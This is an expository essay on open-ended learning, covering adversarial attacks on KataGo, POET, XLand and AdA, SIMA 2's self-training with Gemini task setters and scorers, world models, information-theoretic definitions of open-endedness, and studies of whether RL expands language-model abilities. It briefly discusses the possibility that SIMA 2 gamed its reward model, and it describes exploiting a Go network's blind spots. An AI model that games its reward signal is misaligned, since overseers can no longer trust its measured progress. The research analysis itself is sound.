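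The first adversary used 0.13% of KataGo's training compute and won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers then blocked this trick with a hand-written rule and trained a new adversary, which got KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo apparently did not detect the danger in time. The new adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo with enough search to be superhuman, and 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. This attack used less than 14% of KataGo's training compute.

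KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, amateurs easily beat these adversaries, and the adversaries beat KataGo. Some researchers had expected such cycles to disappear from real games at high levels of skill. The ring attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs that the adversaries had never played, and human experts learned to carry it out unaided.

Self-play corrects a mistake only when the opponent can exploit it to win games. KataGo trained against itself, so its opponent had the same weakness and no incentive to create the positions that would expose it. In theory, idealised forms of self-play converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but real self-play trains a finite network on the games its own policy produces.

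Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already tried one of them, starting a small share of self-play games (0.08% at first) from hand-written positions containing the dangerous rings. For another, the researchers alternately trained an adversary and a defender for nine rounds, with the defender playing 18% of its games against the latest adversary. These two defences worked well against the attacks used in training, but new adversaries still beat them.

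| Defended program | New attack | Attacker's wins | Positions searched per move by the defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Induces KataGo to give away two stones, with no ring involved | 91% | 512 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, May 2024, after practice against both attacks above | Larger ring | 56% | 65,536 |
| Defender after nine rounds | Ring around a very small group | 42% | 65,536 |
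| Defender after nine rounds | Long ring, from an adversary trained separately | 81% | 512 |

For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small local patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. Ring attacks beat that program too, so the convolutional design is an unlikely cause of the weakness. Self-play itself remains a leading possible explanation, though nobody has shown this directly. The defences did make attacks harder to train against defenders that searched deeply, and the attackers' win rates fell. But people who know the idea behind the ring attacks find all of them about equally easy to defend against, whereas the networks seemed to learn each version separately.

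KataGo kept getting stronger while these weaknesses remained. Its rating measured its average strength against the kind of play it saw in training, so the rating could rise even if KataGo still had gaps that a weak player could exploit. An outside opponent could find these gaps because it was rewarded for beating KataGo, regardless of how well it played Go in general.

### Many tasks instead of one

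One response to the limits of a single game is to give the agent an enormous number of different tasks. POET, which Rui Wang, Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Kenneth Stanley introduced in 2019, generates these tasks itself. It keeps a population of two-dimensional obstacle courses, each paired with a simulated two-legged walker that is learning to cross it. The program creates new courses by altering old ones and discards any that are too easy or too hard for the current walkers. It also regularly checks whether a walker from one course does better on another course than the walker already paired with it. The courses get harder as the walkers improve, much as a self-play opponent improves with the player. However, every task still consists of walking across a stretch of ground.

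DeepMind's XLand, from 2021, is much broader. It generates three-dimensional worlds and games to play in them, such as finding, moving or combining objects. AdA, short for Adaptive Agent, trained in a later version of XLand with 25 billion possible task variants. Its training prioritised the tasks from which it could currently learn the most. Hughes and colleagues describe how AdA became able over time to handle an ever wider range of worlds it had not trained on, some at the first attempt and others after a few tries.

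AdA's gains in new abilities began to level off after about a month. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to the limited richness of the tasks and the size of AdA's network. The 25 billion task variants are combinations of layouts and rules, and 35 binary digits are enough to give each one its own label. Once an agent has learned how the ingredients work and combine, it can learn little from most of the remaining variants. A larger network might have kept learning for longer in the same worlds, but it could have learned only what those worlds contained.

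### Practice without human scoring

POET and XLand have built-in ways of measuring success, but commercial video games usually don't give outside programs the data needed to tell whether a player has, for example, picked the berries. In *SIMA 2*, Google DeepMind's SIMA Team (2025) built a system in which language models supply both the tasks and the scores.

SIMA 2, released as a research preview at the end of 2025, is a version of Google's Gemini Flash-Lite model. It plays as a person would, seeing the screen and writing text that software converts into key presses and mouse movements. Engineers first trained it to imitate recordings of people playing, which made up most of its training data. They then used reinforcement learning on tasks with verifiable results. Without gameplay training, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded on only 3.2% of the automatically scored tasks in the training environments,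 and the larger Gemini Pro on only 7.0%. SIMA 2 roughly doubled its predecessor's success rate and came close to that of experienced players.

The team then put SIMA 2 in ASKA, a Viking survival game that was in none of its earlier training. Given the current state of the game, a Gemini model, the task setter, proposes a task that the agent can probably do. The agent attempts it, and another Gemini model, the reward model, scores the video from 0 to 100 for completing the task without unnecessary actions. A score of 50 or more counts as success. The agent trains on its scored attempts, and the cycle repeats. People had tuned the scoring instructions on a small set of attempts so that the scores would agree with human preferences, but they gave no demonstrations of ASKA.

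The agent initially succeeded at fewer than a quarter of the tasks on a fixed list. After several rounds, it scored above 50 on every task, and its average score was higher than that of people who had played the game for at least several hours. It learned, for example, to put out a campfire and to find a rain collector. When the task setter chose the tasks, the agent also learned to use ASKA's unfamiliar crafting menu.

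The scores come from the same reward model that trained the agent, so they could rise because the agent had learned what that model rewards. A separate test reduces this worry. The researchers gave the agent instructions by hand and measured how far it got through the game's sequence of technologies. The self-trained agent got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour. The game determines whether a shelter exists, so this result doesn't depend on Gemini's scoring.

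The SIMA Team suggest that such an agent could go on inventing and learning new tasks endlessly. The experiments cover a much shorter period and show an agent catching up with experienced players on tasks those players can already do. The task list is fixed and the maximum score is 100, which limits how much improvement the experiments can show. The results don't show whether the task setter would keep finding useful new tasks after about a month, when AdA's progress began to level off.

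### Practice inside a learned simulator

SIMA 2 also trained in worlds generated by Genie 3. Genie 3 is a world model, a neural network that generates the next image of a scene in response to the player's actions. It can create a new photorealistic world from a written description. SIMA 2 practised mainly navigation tasks in generated cities, such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop. It improved on nearly all of them, often by 25 points or more. It also improved on most of the tasks tested in generated natural landscapes, where it had not practised.

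A generator of this kind removes the need for engineers to build each world, so the supply of scenes is practically unlimited. But a world model learns from recordings, and their limits come back with it. Let D₀ be the data that trained the agent beforehand and D the recordings that trained the world model. Everything that happens in the simulator follows from D₀, D and random numbers. By the data-processing inequality, the agent's parameters θ after any amount of practice satisfy

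I(W; θ) ≤ I(W; D₀, D)

where W again stands for the unknown facts about the world. Practice can bring out consequences of the recordings that the agent had not yet worked out, and this can be a large gain. It can't supply a fact that neither dataset contains.

Suppose the recordings show cars braking only on dry roads. When the agent brakes on ice, the world model still has to generate the next image, and it will probably extrapolate from dry roads. If so, the agent will learn to brake on ice as if it had the grip of dry tarmac. More practice will strengthen this mistake, because braking this way raises the agent's score in the simulator.

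People use learned simulators anyway because it is hard to train agents in the real world. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026), a survey by groups in Shanghai, Zhejiang and Singapore, lists the problems: real trials are slow and expensive, some mistakes cannot be undone, the agent finds out what an action does only after taking it, and nobody can run thousands of copies of a physical robot cheaply. The survey treats a world model as a stand-in for reality that stays useful only while real data keep it accurate, and warns that a model that makes wrong predictions with high confidence can be worse than none. The most ambitious arrangement it describes uses evidence from the real environment to update both the agent and the simulator during training. In the braking example, a few real stops on ice could correct the simulator, and the agent could then do most of its practice in simulation.

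### Surprise is not the same as improvement

A finite task set, a small network, a self-play opponent that shares the agent's blind spots and a simulator with missing facts can all stop progress. A general definition of open-endedness should make clear what these limits have in common. The formal definition by Hughes and colleagues requires a system's products to be both novel and learnable. In it, ℓ(t, T) is an observer's average error in predicting product number T after seeing the first t products.

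- Novel: for every t and every T > t, there is a later T′ > T with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T).
- Learnable: whenever t < t′ < T, ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T).

In AdA's case, the products are successive versions of the agent, and the observer tries to predict what each version can do. The novelty condition fails when later versions are no harder to predict than earlier ones. Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that keeps designing new aircraft. It would be open-ended to a student of aerospace engineering, but a mouse could learn nothing from the designs, and a superintelligent alien might find none of them surprising.

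The inequalities require surprise to keep growing, but it can stay below a fixed limit. For example, if ℓ(t, T) = 1/t + 1 − 1/T, both conditions always hold, but the error never reaches 2. A system could therefore meet the definition while adding less and less surprise.

In *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, Zhu and Van Roy (2026) raise the more basic objection that an agent can keep producing novel, learnable policies without acquiring any information that helps it perform better. They propose instead to measure how much an agent must know about its environment to perform as well as it does.

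### The bit-equivalent

Their definition applies to bandits, a simple kind of environment named after the slot machine. At each step, the agent chooses an action and receives a reward, and no action affects what later actions will do. Let W be the unknown facts about the environment and A the chosen action. The bit-equivalent of an average reward ρ is

B_ρ = the smallest I(W; A) among all ways of choosing A that give an average reward of at least ρ

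To earn a given average reward, an agent's choices must reflect at least a certain amount of information about the environment. In the example of the lamp with eight switches from the discussion of data processing, suppose the reward is 1 if the agent presses the right switch and 0 otherwise. Pressing at random earns 1/8 on average and needs no information. Pressing the right switch every time needs 3 bits. An average reward of 1/2 needs only about 0.6 bits, because the agent can be wrong half the time.

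Zhu and Van Roy call an environment open-ended if some agent can keep raising its reward so that the bit-equivalent, averaged over the first T steps, grows at least in proportion to T. Such an agent must keep acquiring useful information at a steady rate.

No bandit with a finite set of actions 𝒜 can meet this condition. The proof takes one line:

I(W; A) = H(A) − H(A | W) ≤ H(A) ≤ log |𝒜|

Here H(A) is the entropy of the action, the uncertainty about which action the agent will choose, and |𝒜| is the number of actions. The conditional entropy H(A | W) can't be negative, so dropping it can't make the right-hand side smaller. Entropy is greatest when all the actions are equally likely, and then it equals log |𝒜|. No choice of action can reflect more information than this, so no level of reward can require more, and neither can an average over time. For the lamp, the cap is log₂ 8, or 3 bits.

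The cap holds even when the agent learns far more than that about its environment. Suppose each of the eight switches gives its own fixed reward, a number between 0 and 1 with infinitely many decimal places. One press would then reveal an infinite amount of information. Nearly all of it would be useless, because the agent only needs to know which switch gives the largest reward, and 3 bits are enough to identify that switch.

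An infinite number of actions doesn't guarantee open-endedness either. Suppose there are infinitely many switches whose average rewards are independent draws from the same distribution. After T steps, the agent has tried at most T switches and can't tell the rest apart. It needs no more than log T bits to identify the best one it has tried, and log T grows much too slowly for open-endedness. The agent can always test another switch, but what it learns about one doesn't help it predict the next, and the two pieces of knowledge can't be combined.

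### What makes a bandit insatiable

Zhu and Van Roy then construct a bandit, which they call insatiable, that does meet their definition. It also has infinitely many switches, but an action can turn on any finite number of them at once. Each switch has a fixed, unknown value drawn from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 1. The reward is the sum of the values of the switches that are on, plus noise.

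An agent that doesn't know any switch's value should leave them all off and earn zero, because turning on a switch at random loses one point on average. But about 16% of the switches have positive values. An agent that knew the values of the first m switches could turn on only the good ones and earn about 0.083m points on average, or 83 points for a thousand switches. It could earn more by learning about the next thousand, because what it already knows stays useful. The reward can therefore keep growing with the agent's knowledge, and no finite amount of information is enough to reach every level of reward.

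The agent also needs a suitable way to explore. Thompson sampling, a standard method, draws one guess about the world from the agent's current beliefs and has the agent act as though it were true. It fails here because about 16% of the infinitely many untested switches look good in any such guess, so the agent tries to turn on infinitely many of them. As it is allowed more switches, its expected reward falls towards minus infinity. Restricting it to the first M switches prevents this but caps the bit-equivalent at M bits. The method that works considers a limited number of switches at a time and raises the limit on a suitable schedule. The proof shows that such a schedule exists, but a designer has to supply it, which Zhu and Van Roy acknowledge as a weakness.

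A variant with bounded rewards also counts as open-ended. Its reward is always 0 or 1, and the sum of the values determines the probability of a 1. That probability can get closer to 1 without reaching it, and each further step takes more information. The agent's average reward therefore has a ceiling, and its gains shrink. The definition tracks how much an agent must keep learning, so measuring how much better the agent gets still requires looking at the rewards.

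### What the theory leaves out

The bit-equivalent measures the gain from new observations but misses the other source of gain, computation, which epiplexity tries to measure. Its proofs cover bandits, but one can apply it to Go by treating a complete strategy as a single action. The rules fully specify the game, so the bit-equivalent of every level of play is zero. A game can therefore fail this test of open-endedness and still give an agent with limited computing power more to work out than it will ever finish.

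The counting argument also applies beyond bandits. Suppose an agent's whole policy is stored in n parameters of 16 bits each. There are at most 2^(16n) different settings, so the policy can hold at most 16n bits of information about the environment. A richer world doesn't raise this cap. Hughes and colleagues give the size of AdA's network as one reason it plateaued. That is a practical limit of this kind, although a network usually stops improving long before it reaches the cap. An agent that improves for ever in a world of unknown facts must eventually gain more memory or find better uses for the memory it has.

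### If the world is too big to learn

Javed and Sutton's big world hypothesis is instead that an agent will always be too small to represent the world exactly, so it must keep revising its approximations. In his interview with Sequoia Capital, Sutton objects even to the phrase "continual learning", because he regards all learning as continual. Oak Lab's target is an agent with a trillion parameters. At 16 bits each, they would occupy two terabytes, which is very little compared with the world.

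If the hypothesis is true, an agent that keeps learning should usually do better than one of the same size that stops, because it can use its limited memory for whatever matters now. A delivery robot could learn the streets of one district in detail, then replace most of that knowledge when it moves to another. It would always have something to learn, but it might deliver parcels no faster in the tenth district than in the first. The hypothesis therefore supports endless learning more directly than endless improvement.

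For improvement to continue as well, the world would have to resemble the insatiable bandit more than a row of unrelated switches. New facts would have to keep raising the agent's performance and combine with what it already knows. The agent would also have to keep finding them at a steady rate, even though the easiest experiments tend to come first and later ones may take more effort. The world would have to change slowly enough that old knowledge stayed mostly useful. And the agent would have to remain able to learn, an ability neural networks can lose during long training. Science and technology give some reason for optimism, since discoveries in one field often become tools in another. But people made those discoveries with a growing population, better instruments and written records, so their history isn't evidence that a single agent of fixed size could do the same.

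## Does reinforcement learning take a language model beyond its training text?

Unlike AlphaZero, a language model can already solve some hard problems occasionally when reinforcement learning begins, because it was pretrained on human text. Reinforcement learning may only make it produce those solutions more often. In that case, the base model would limit improvement, and the loop would still depend on the fixed dataset it was meant to escape. Researchers have argued about this since 2025, partly because they disagree about what counts as a new ability.

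### What the best possible policy looks like

Many training set-ups subtract a penalty when the policy drifts away from a reference model, which is usually the model that training started from. For a single prompt, let π₀(y) be the reference model's probability of giving answer y, r(y) the reward for that answer, and β the strength of the penalty. Training looks for the policy π that maximises

Σ π(y) r(y) − β KL(π‖π₀)

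where the KL divergence measures how far π has moved from π₀. To find the maximum, define a new distribution

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging the objective in terms of π* gives

β log Z − β KL(π‖π*)

Only the second term depends on π, and it is largest when π equals π*. The best policy is therefore the base model's distribution with each answer's probability reweighted by exp(r/β).

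Suppose β is 0.2, and a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. The odds of a correct answer then rise by a factor of e⁵, about 148, so a base model that is right 1% of the time becomes right 60% of the time. But if π₀(y) is zero, π*(y) is also zero, however large the reward.

Taken literally, this limit is weak. A language model gives every token a probability above zero, so no answer is strictly impossible. The penalty can also be tiny. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with β at 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. If we ignore how the algorithm rescales rewards, one such stage could multiply the odds of a correct answer by e¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³⁴, which in theory would make almost any correct answer nearly certain. But an update can directly reinforce only the answers that the policy samples, and an answer with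 a probability of one in 10¹⁰⁰ will never come up. In practice, exploration limits training much more than the penalty does.

The formula also predicts, wrongly, that training does not lower the success rate on any problem or reduce the variety of the model's correct solutions. Ideal training would multiply the probabilities of all correct answers to a problem by the same factor, so their relative proportions would stay the same.

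### One attempt and many attempts

Researchers try to separate new abilities from better odds with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a pass@1 of 1%, but its pass@256 is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92%. If training raised the success rate to 60%, pass@1 would increase sixtyfold, while pass@256 could rise by only 8 points. But a rise in pass@256 across a whole benchmark means the model now solves problems it used to fail hundreds of times in a row.

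Training can also raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. On a two-problem test, a base model that solves one problem 30% of the time and the other 1% of the time has an average pass@1 of 15.5% and an average pass@256 of about 96%. If training raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero, average pass@1 rises to 45% and average pass@256 falls to 50%.

### Why hard problems teach nothing

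A success rate of 1% is plenty when a model gets 256 attempts, but it gives training very little to work with. In a group of eight rollouts, all eight fail with probability 0.99⁸, or 92%. The update is then zero, as it was for the eight failing Fibonacci programs. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give the general formula. A group of G independent rollouts contains both successes and failures with probability

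1 − (1 − p)ᴳ − pᴳ

| Success rate | Chance that a group of eight gives any signal |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.08% |
| 1% | 7.7% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 90% | 57% |
| 99% | 7.7% |

GRPO gives a rare success a lot of weight. It divides each reward's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation, so a single success among eight rollouts gets a weight of about +2.6 and each failure about −0.4. But successes are rare on the problems where the model has most to learn. Larger groups make a success more likely but take proportionally more computation. When the chance p that a rollout succeeds is small, a group of G rollouts has a chance of roughly G times p of producing a signal, so a problem with a hundredth of the success rate needs about a hundred times as many rollouts.

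### DeepSeek-R1-Zero as the demonstration

A result from DeepSeek-R1-Zero in January 2025 made many people expect language models to improve themselves. DeepSeek had skipped the imitation stage because it hypothesized that human reasoning patterns might limit what the model would explore. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions with 16 answers per question.

On the 2024 problems of the AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, the model's accuracy on a single attempt (pass@1) rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common answer from 16 attempts, a method called self-consistency, raised accuracy to 86.7%. Both scores are far above the average human competitor's. The model's answers grew longer throughout training, and it increasingly rechecked its steps and tried alternatives, although DeepSeek rewarded only the final answer and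 the format. Performance jumped again after step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to about 65,000 tokens.

These numbers show a very large gain in reliability. But DeepSeek scored the model on one attempt or a vote among sixteen attempts, so we can't tell whether the base model could already have solved the same problems in a few hundred tries.

A rough count of information suggests that most of the skill was already in the network in some form before the run. The run scored about 5.3 million answers as right or wrong. Each score carries at most one bit, so together they carried less than 0.7 megabytes, which is tiny compared with a pretraining corpus. The gain was almost entirely computational, in that training made what the network had absorbed from text much more usable.

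### The challenge from large k

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with their trained versions, giving each up to 1,024 attempts per problem in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when given few attempts. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

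They also followed one 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B, through a training run on 2,000 competition problems, with 821 others held back for testing.

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, test problems | pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
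| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

More training made the model more reliable but steadily reduced the number of problems it could solve at all. Of the 30 AIME problems from 2024, the base model solved 23 at least once and a trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

Some correct AIME answers could be lucky guesses, since every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Random guessing would get 23% of the problems right at least once in 256 tries, and 64% in 1,024. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. For most of these problems, at least one attempt had sound reasoning, but there were only six or seven problems per model. The programming results followed the same pattern and are better evidence, because a program will hardly ever pass a full set of tests by luck.

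Under the ideal formula, no problem gets harder, so the fall in pass@256 must come from factors the formula leaves out. The same network handles every problem, so an update that helps with common problems can damage behavior needed for a rare one. Training also uses only a small sample of the possible answers. Loss of variety (entropy collapse) explains part of the fall. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's randomness to match the base model's, its coverage improved slightly but remained below the base model's.

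The run in the table also used only 2,000 problems. At 128 prompts per step, it went through them about 29 times in 450 steps. Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 rose by 16 points on those problems but by only 3 on the test set. Over those steps the model was mostly learning the particular problems, so the results in the table may reflect the effects of repetition more than those of long training as such.

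Yue and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with distillation, in which a model learns to imitate solutions written by a stronger one. A distilled 7-billion-parameter model solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts per problem (k) they tested. A network of that size can therefore have wider coverage than the base model, but reinforcement learning did not produce it. They limit their conclusion to current methods and suggest better exploration and longer interaction with an environment as remedies. Six reinforcement-learning algorithms gave similar results, so a small change to the update rule is unlikely to be enough.

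### A reply from longer training

Liu, Diao and colleagues replied within weeks with *ProRL* (2025), short for prolonged reinforcement learning. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Liu's team trained a model of only 1.5 billion parameters for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours on a mixture of reasoning tasks. A KL penalty, periodic resets and controls on entropy kept the run stable. The trained model rivalled larger ones on some benchmarks, and Liu and colleagues reported that it found solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities.

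The resets fit the reweighting formula. If each stage reached its optimum and then became the next reference, m stages would give a policy proportional to π₀(y) exp(m r(y)/β). The penalty would no longer keep the model near its starting point, but an answer with zero probability under π₀ would still have zero probability. If ProRL reached new solutions, it did so by making rare steps common enough to be sampled in new combinations. Small models and varied puzzles leave more room for this than competition mathematics with a Qwen model already trained on a lot of mathematics. The two papers differ in model, tasks, length of training and stabilisers, so neither refutes the other.

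### Sharper steps and longer chains

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, February 2026) proposes a mechanism for such new combinations. It starts from the fact that a solution with several steps fails if any one step fails. If a model gets each of five independent steps right 30% of the time, it gets the whole chain right 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, of the time. If training raises the success rate of each step to 70%, a little over twice the original rate, the whole chain succeeds 17% of the time, about 70 times as often as before.

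They tested this with four invented systems of calculation, chosen so that the models could not have seen the tasks in pretraining. In one, each element is a group of three letters, and two elements are combined by adding the alphabet positions of their matching letters, counting from A = 0 and wrapping round after Z. Combining A, C, Z with B, B, C gives B, D, B. Six models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families trained for 100 steps on 12,800 problems with one operation each. The test used 800 problems with two to five operations.

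Of the test problems that a base model had failed in all 128 attempts, 22.6% became reliably solvable, which Wang and colleagues define as a success rate of at least 12.5%. The average success rate on these problems was about 60%. Performance on a chain also followed the product of the success rates on its separate steps, with correlations of 0.69 to 0.96. However, Llama and Gemma models got worse at some single operations they had already mastered, while Qwen models lost little.

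Whether this is a new ability depends on the definition. A model that solves a problem in 0.24% of attempts has about a 73% chance of failing 128 times in a row, but a 91% chance of succeeding at least once in a thousand attempts. Many of these solutions may not be new if "new" means that the base model could never produce them, but they are new in practice for anyone who has to use or train the model.

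The training signal changes even more than the success rate. With groups of eight, a five-step chain with a 0.24% success rate gives a signal in about 2% of groups, whereas a single step with a 30% success rate gives one in 94%. The model can therefore learn from practising single steps when practising chains would be nearly useless. Once practice has raised the success rate on each step to 70%, the five-step chain gives a signal in 77% of groups, and training can move on to chains and use them as parts of longer ones. Wang and colleagues ran only the first stage of this process. The full process is the best available reason to think that reweighting could take a model far beyond its starting point, provided that hard problems break down into steps the model can practise and a verifier can check.

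### A curriculum with a teacher

In a June 2026 curriculum study, Cai and colleagues target the hard problems directly. In each of three rounds, they sample 256 answers to every training problem to find which problems the current model solves easily, rarely or never. A stronger model writes solutions to a few problems near the edge of the current model's ability, and they train the current model to imitate those solutions. They then apply ordinary reinforcement learning to a range of problems, chosen so that the model can sometimes solve enough of them.

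They tested five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500, a set of 500 easier competition problems. Their method raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Across all the models, the number of problem attempts with no success in 256 samples fell from 538 to 350, with 226 new successes and 38 new failures.

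The teacher makes these results hard to interpret. It wrote only 20 to 43 solutions per round, but Yue and colleagues had shown that imitating a stronger model widens coverage. Cai and colleagues compare the full method with the base model and with ordinary reinforcement learning. They don't report results for the teacher's solutions without reinforcement learning, or for the curriculum without the teacher. The study shows that a little outside help can make a hard problem trainable, but not how much reinforcement learning could do alone.

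Some of the starting scores are also suspiciously low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which DeepSeek distilled specifically for reasoning, scores 0% on AIME 2024 with one attempt and 15% on MATH500. A short output limit or a problem with answer formats could produce such scores, in which case part of the gain would come from learning to finish an answer properly. The curriculum also doesn't always beat ordinary reinforcement learning. For Qwen3-8B, the ordinary method raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 12% to 37%, slightly more than the curriculum did.

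### A few decisions per answer

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026), Zhang, Lu and colleagues examined what RL changes within an answer. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, which raised its pass@1 on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then built a hybrid of the base and trained models that compares the two models' top tokens at every position. If the tokens match, the hybrid samples from the base model. Otherwise, it uses the trained model's top token.

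The models disagreed at only about 4% of positions, yet the hybrid scored 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from training. The tokens at those positions changed everything that came after them. The hybrid's answers averaged 6,217 tokens, nearly twice the base model's average and close to the trained model's 6,504.

The trained model nearly always begins with "Alright", and forcing the base model to begin with the same word recovered 35% of the gain. Most of the rest depended on making the right choice at the right moment. The trained model often writes "Wait" before it checks a result, but a rule that inserted "Wait" into the base model's answers after certain formulas cut its score to 4.5%. Using the base model's most likely token wherever the two models differed gave a score of 14.7%, so choosing the most likely token more consistently explains only a little of the gain.

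Zhang and colleagues also tried sharpening the base model without any training, by making its most likely answers more likely. This helped a little on MATH500 and brought no consistent gain on AIME. The result counts against the idea that reinforcement learning merely sharpens the base model, but it is consistent with the reweighting formula, in which the reward determines which answers become more likely, including ones the base model rates as unlikely.

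At 256 attempts, the trained model had lost its advantage, solving 61.4% of problems to the base model's 61.6%. The hybrid solved 67.5%. A control that mixed complete answers from the two models, mostly the trained model's, solved only 61.5%, so combining the models within an answer matters. The hybrid's lead over the trained model is statistically clear, but its lead over the base model might be due to chance, since the 95% interval runs from −0.3 to 10.7 points. A pair of 8-billion-parameter models showed the same ordering. The trained model's decisions seem to be more useful than its own coverage suggests, and some of the narrowing looks like an avoidable side effect.

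### Do the results conflict?

| Study | What training supplied | Result at many attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | Repeated practice on 2,000 competition problems | pass@256 on test problems fell from 69.1% to 63.9% |
| Wang and colleagues | Practice on single steps of unfamiliar tasks | 22.6% of tasks with no success in 128 attempts became reliably solvable |
| Cai and colleagues | Reinforcement learning plus 20 to 43 teacher solutions per round | pass@256 rose by 9.8 points on average |
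| Zhang and colleagues | Ordinary training on competition mathematics | No change in pass@256 for the trained model; 5.9 points higher for the hybrid |

These studies mostly agree when read closely. Yue and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues ran similar experiments on familiar mathematics and found nearly the same thing, that reinforcement learning makes a model much more likely to solve a problem in one attempt but not in a few hundred. Cai and colleagues also found this in their ordinary runs, at least on average, but got a different result when they added a teacher. Wang and colleagues chose tasks that were missing from pretraining and could be built from parts, so that a small improvement on each part greatly improves performance on the whole task.

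Researchers still disagree about whether long reinforcement learning on familiar subjects, with no teacher, widens coverage if the problems are varied enough. ProRL is evidence that it can, and the run on 2,000 problems is evidence that repetition alone narrows it. Cai and colleagues calculate that a model with no success in 256 attempts could still have a true success rate as high as 1.2%. These experiments can show that a rare solution became common, but not that the base model would never have found it.

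### Reward curves that approach a ceiling

Since a longer run is the natural response to the doubters, it matters what longer runs do. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on this question. They found that the average success rate R on unseen problems follows an S-shaped curve in the amount of training computation C:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)ᴮ)

R₀ is the starting success rate and A is its ceiling. C_mid is the computation needed to reach half of the possible gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises.

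Their longest run trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics for 100,000 GPU-hours, about what DeepSeek had used for R1-Zero. A curve fitted to the first half of the run predicted the second half closely and put the ceiling at 64.5%. By their fitted values, the model had made 93% of its possible gain after 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% after 100,000, so doubling the computation again would add less than the remaining 2%.

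An S-shaped curve always has a ceiling, so this ceiling could have come from the choice of formula. Khatri and colleagues checked by fitting a power law to the first half of the run. The power law predicted that the success rate would eventually reach 100%, but the run levelled off near 65%.

But the ceiling depends on the model, the set of problems and the training recipe. Using more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised it from 52% to 61% in an early version of the recipe. Longer answers and larger batches each raised it from 61% to 64.5%. A bigger model, with 17 billion active parameters, had a ceiling of 71% and overtook the smaller model's final performance with a sixth of the computation. The curves show that adding computation alone eventually stops helping, much as AdA's progress levelled off in XLand. Because every run trained repeatedly on the same collection of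 about 53,000 problems, the curves don't show what would happen if the problems grew harder as the model improved.

### What frontier mathematics shows

DeepMind's theorem prover AlphaProof, which writes its proofs in a computer-checkable language called Lean, had such a supply of problems. DeepMind's paper *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (2025) describes the system as an agent modelled on AlphaZero that trained on millions of problems, which software had translated from ordinary mathematical language into Lean. A faulty translation does little harm, because the checker tests the proof against the translated statement, and proving the wrong statement is still good practice.

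For the hardest problems, AlphaProof kept training during the attempt. It generated many variants of the problem, learned from those it could prove, and returned to the original. This directly addresses the vanishing training signal, since easier variants produce successes when the original problem produces none. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest of the competition, after days of computation. Together with a separate program for geometry, it earned a silver medallist's score.

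A proof checker also makes large k more useful. Lean can check a million proofs and keep the only valid one, whereas someone asking a chatbot for advice can't read 256 answers to find the right one. An open problem needs to be solved only once. A model with a one-in-a-million chance of proving a theorem on each attempt has a 63% chance of proving it within a million attempts, and it can then be trained on the proof. Coverage therefore matters as much as reliability in mathematics, and ordinary reinforcement learning has the weaker record on coverage.

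In late 2026, AI produced results far beyond olympiad problems. In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. The result came with a proof checked in Lean, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. In November, both companies released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also made with AI, appeared the same month.

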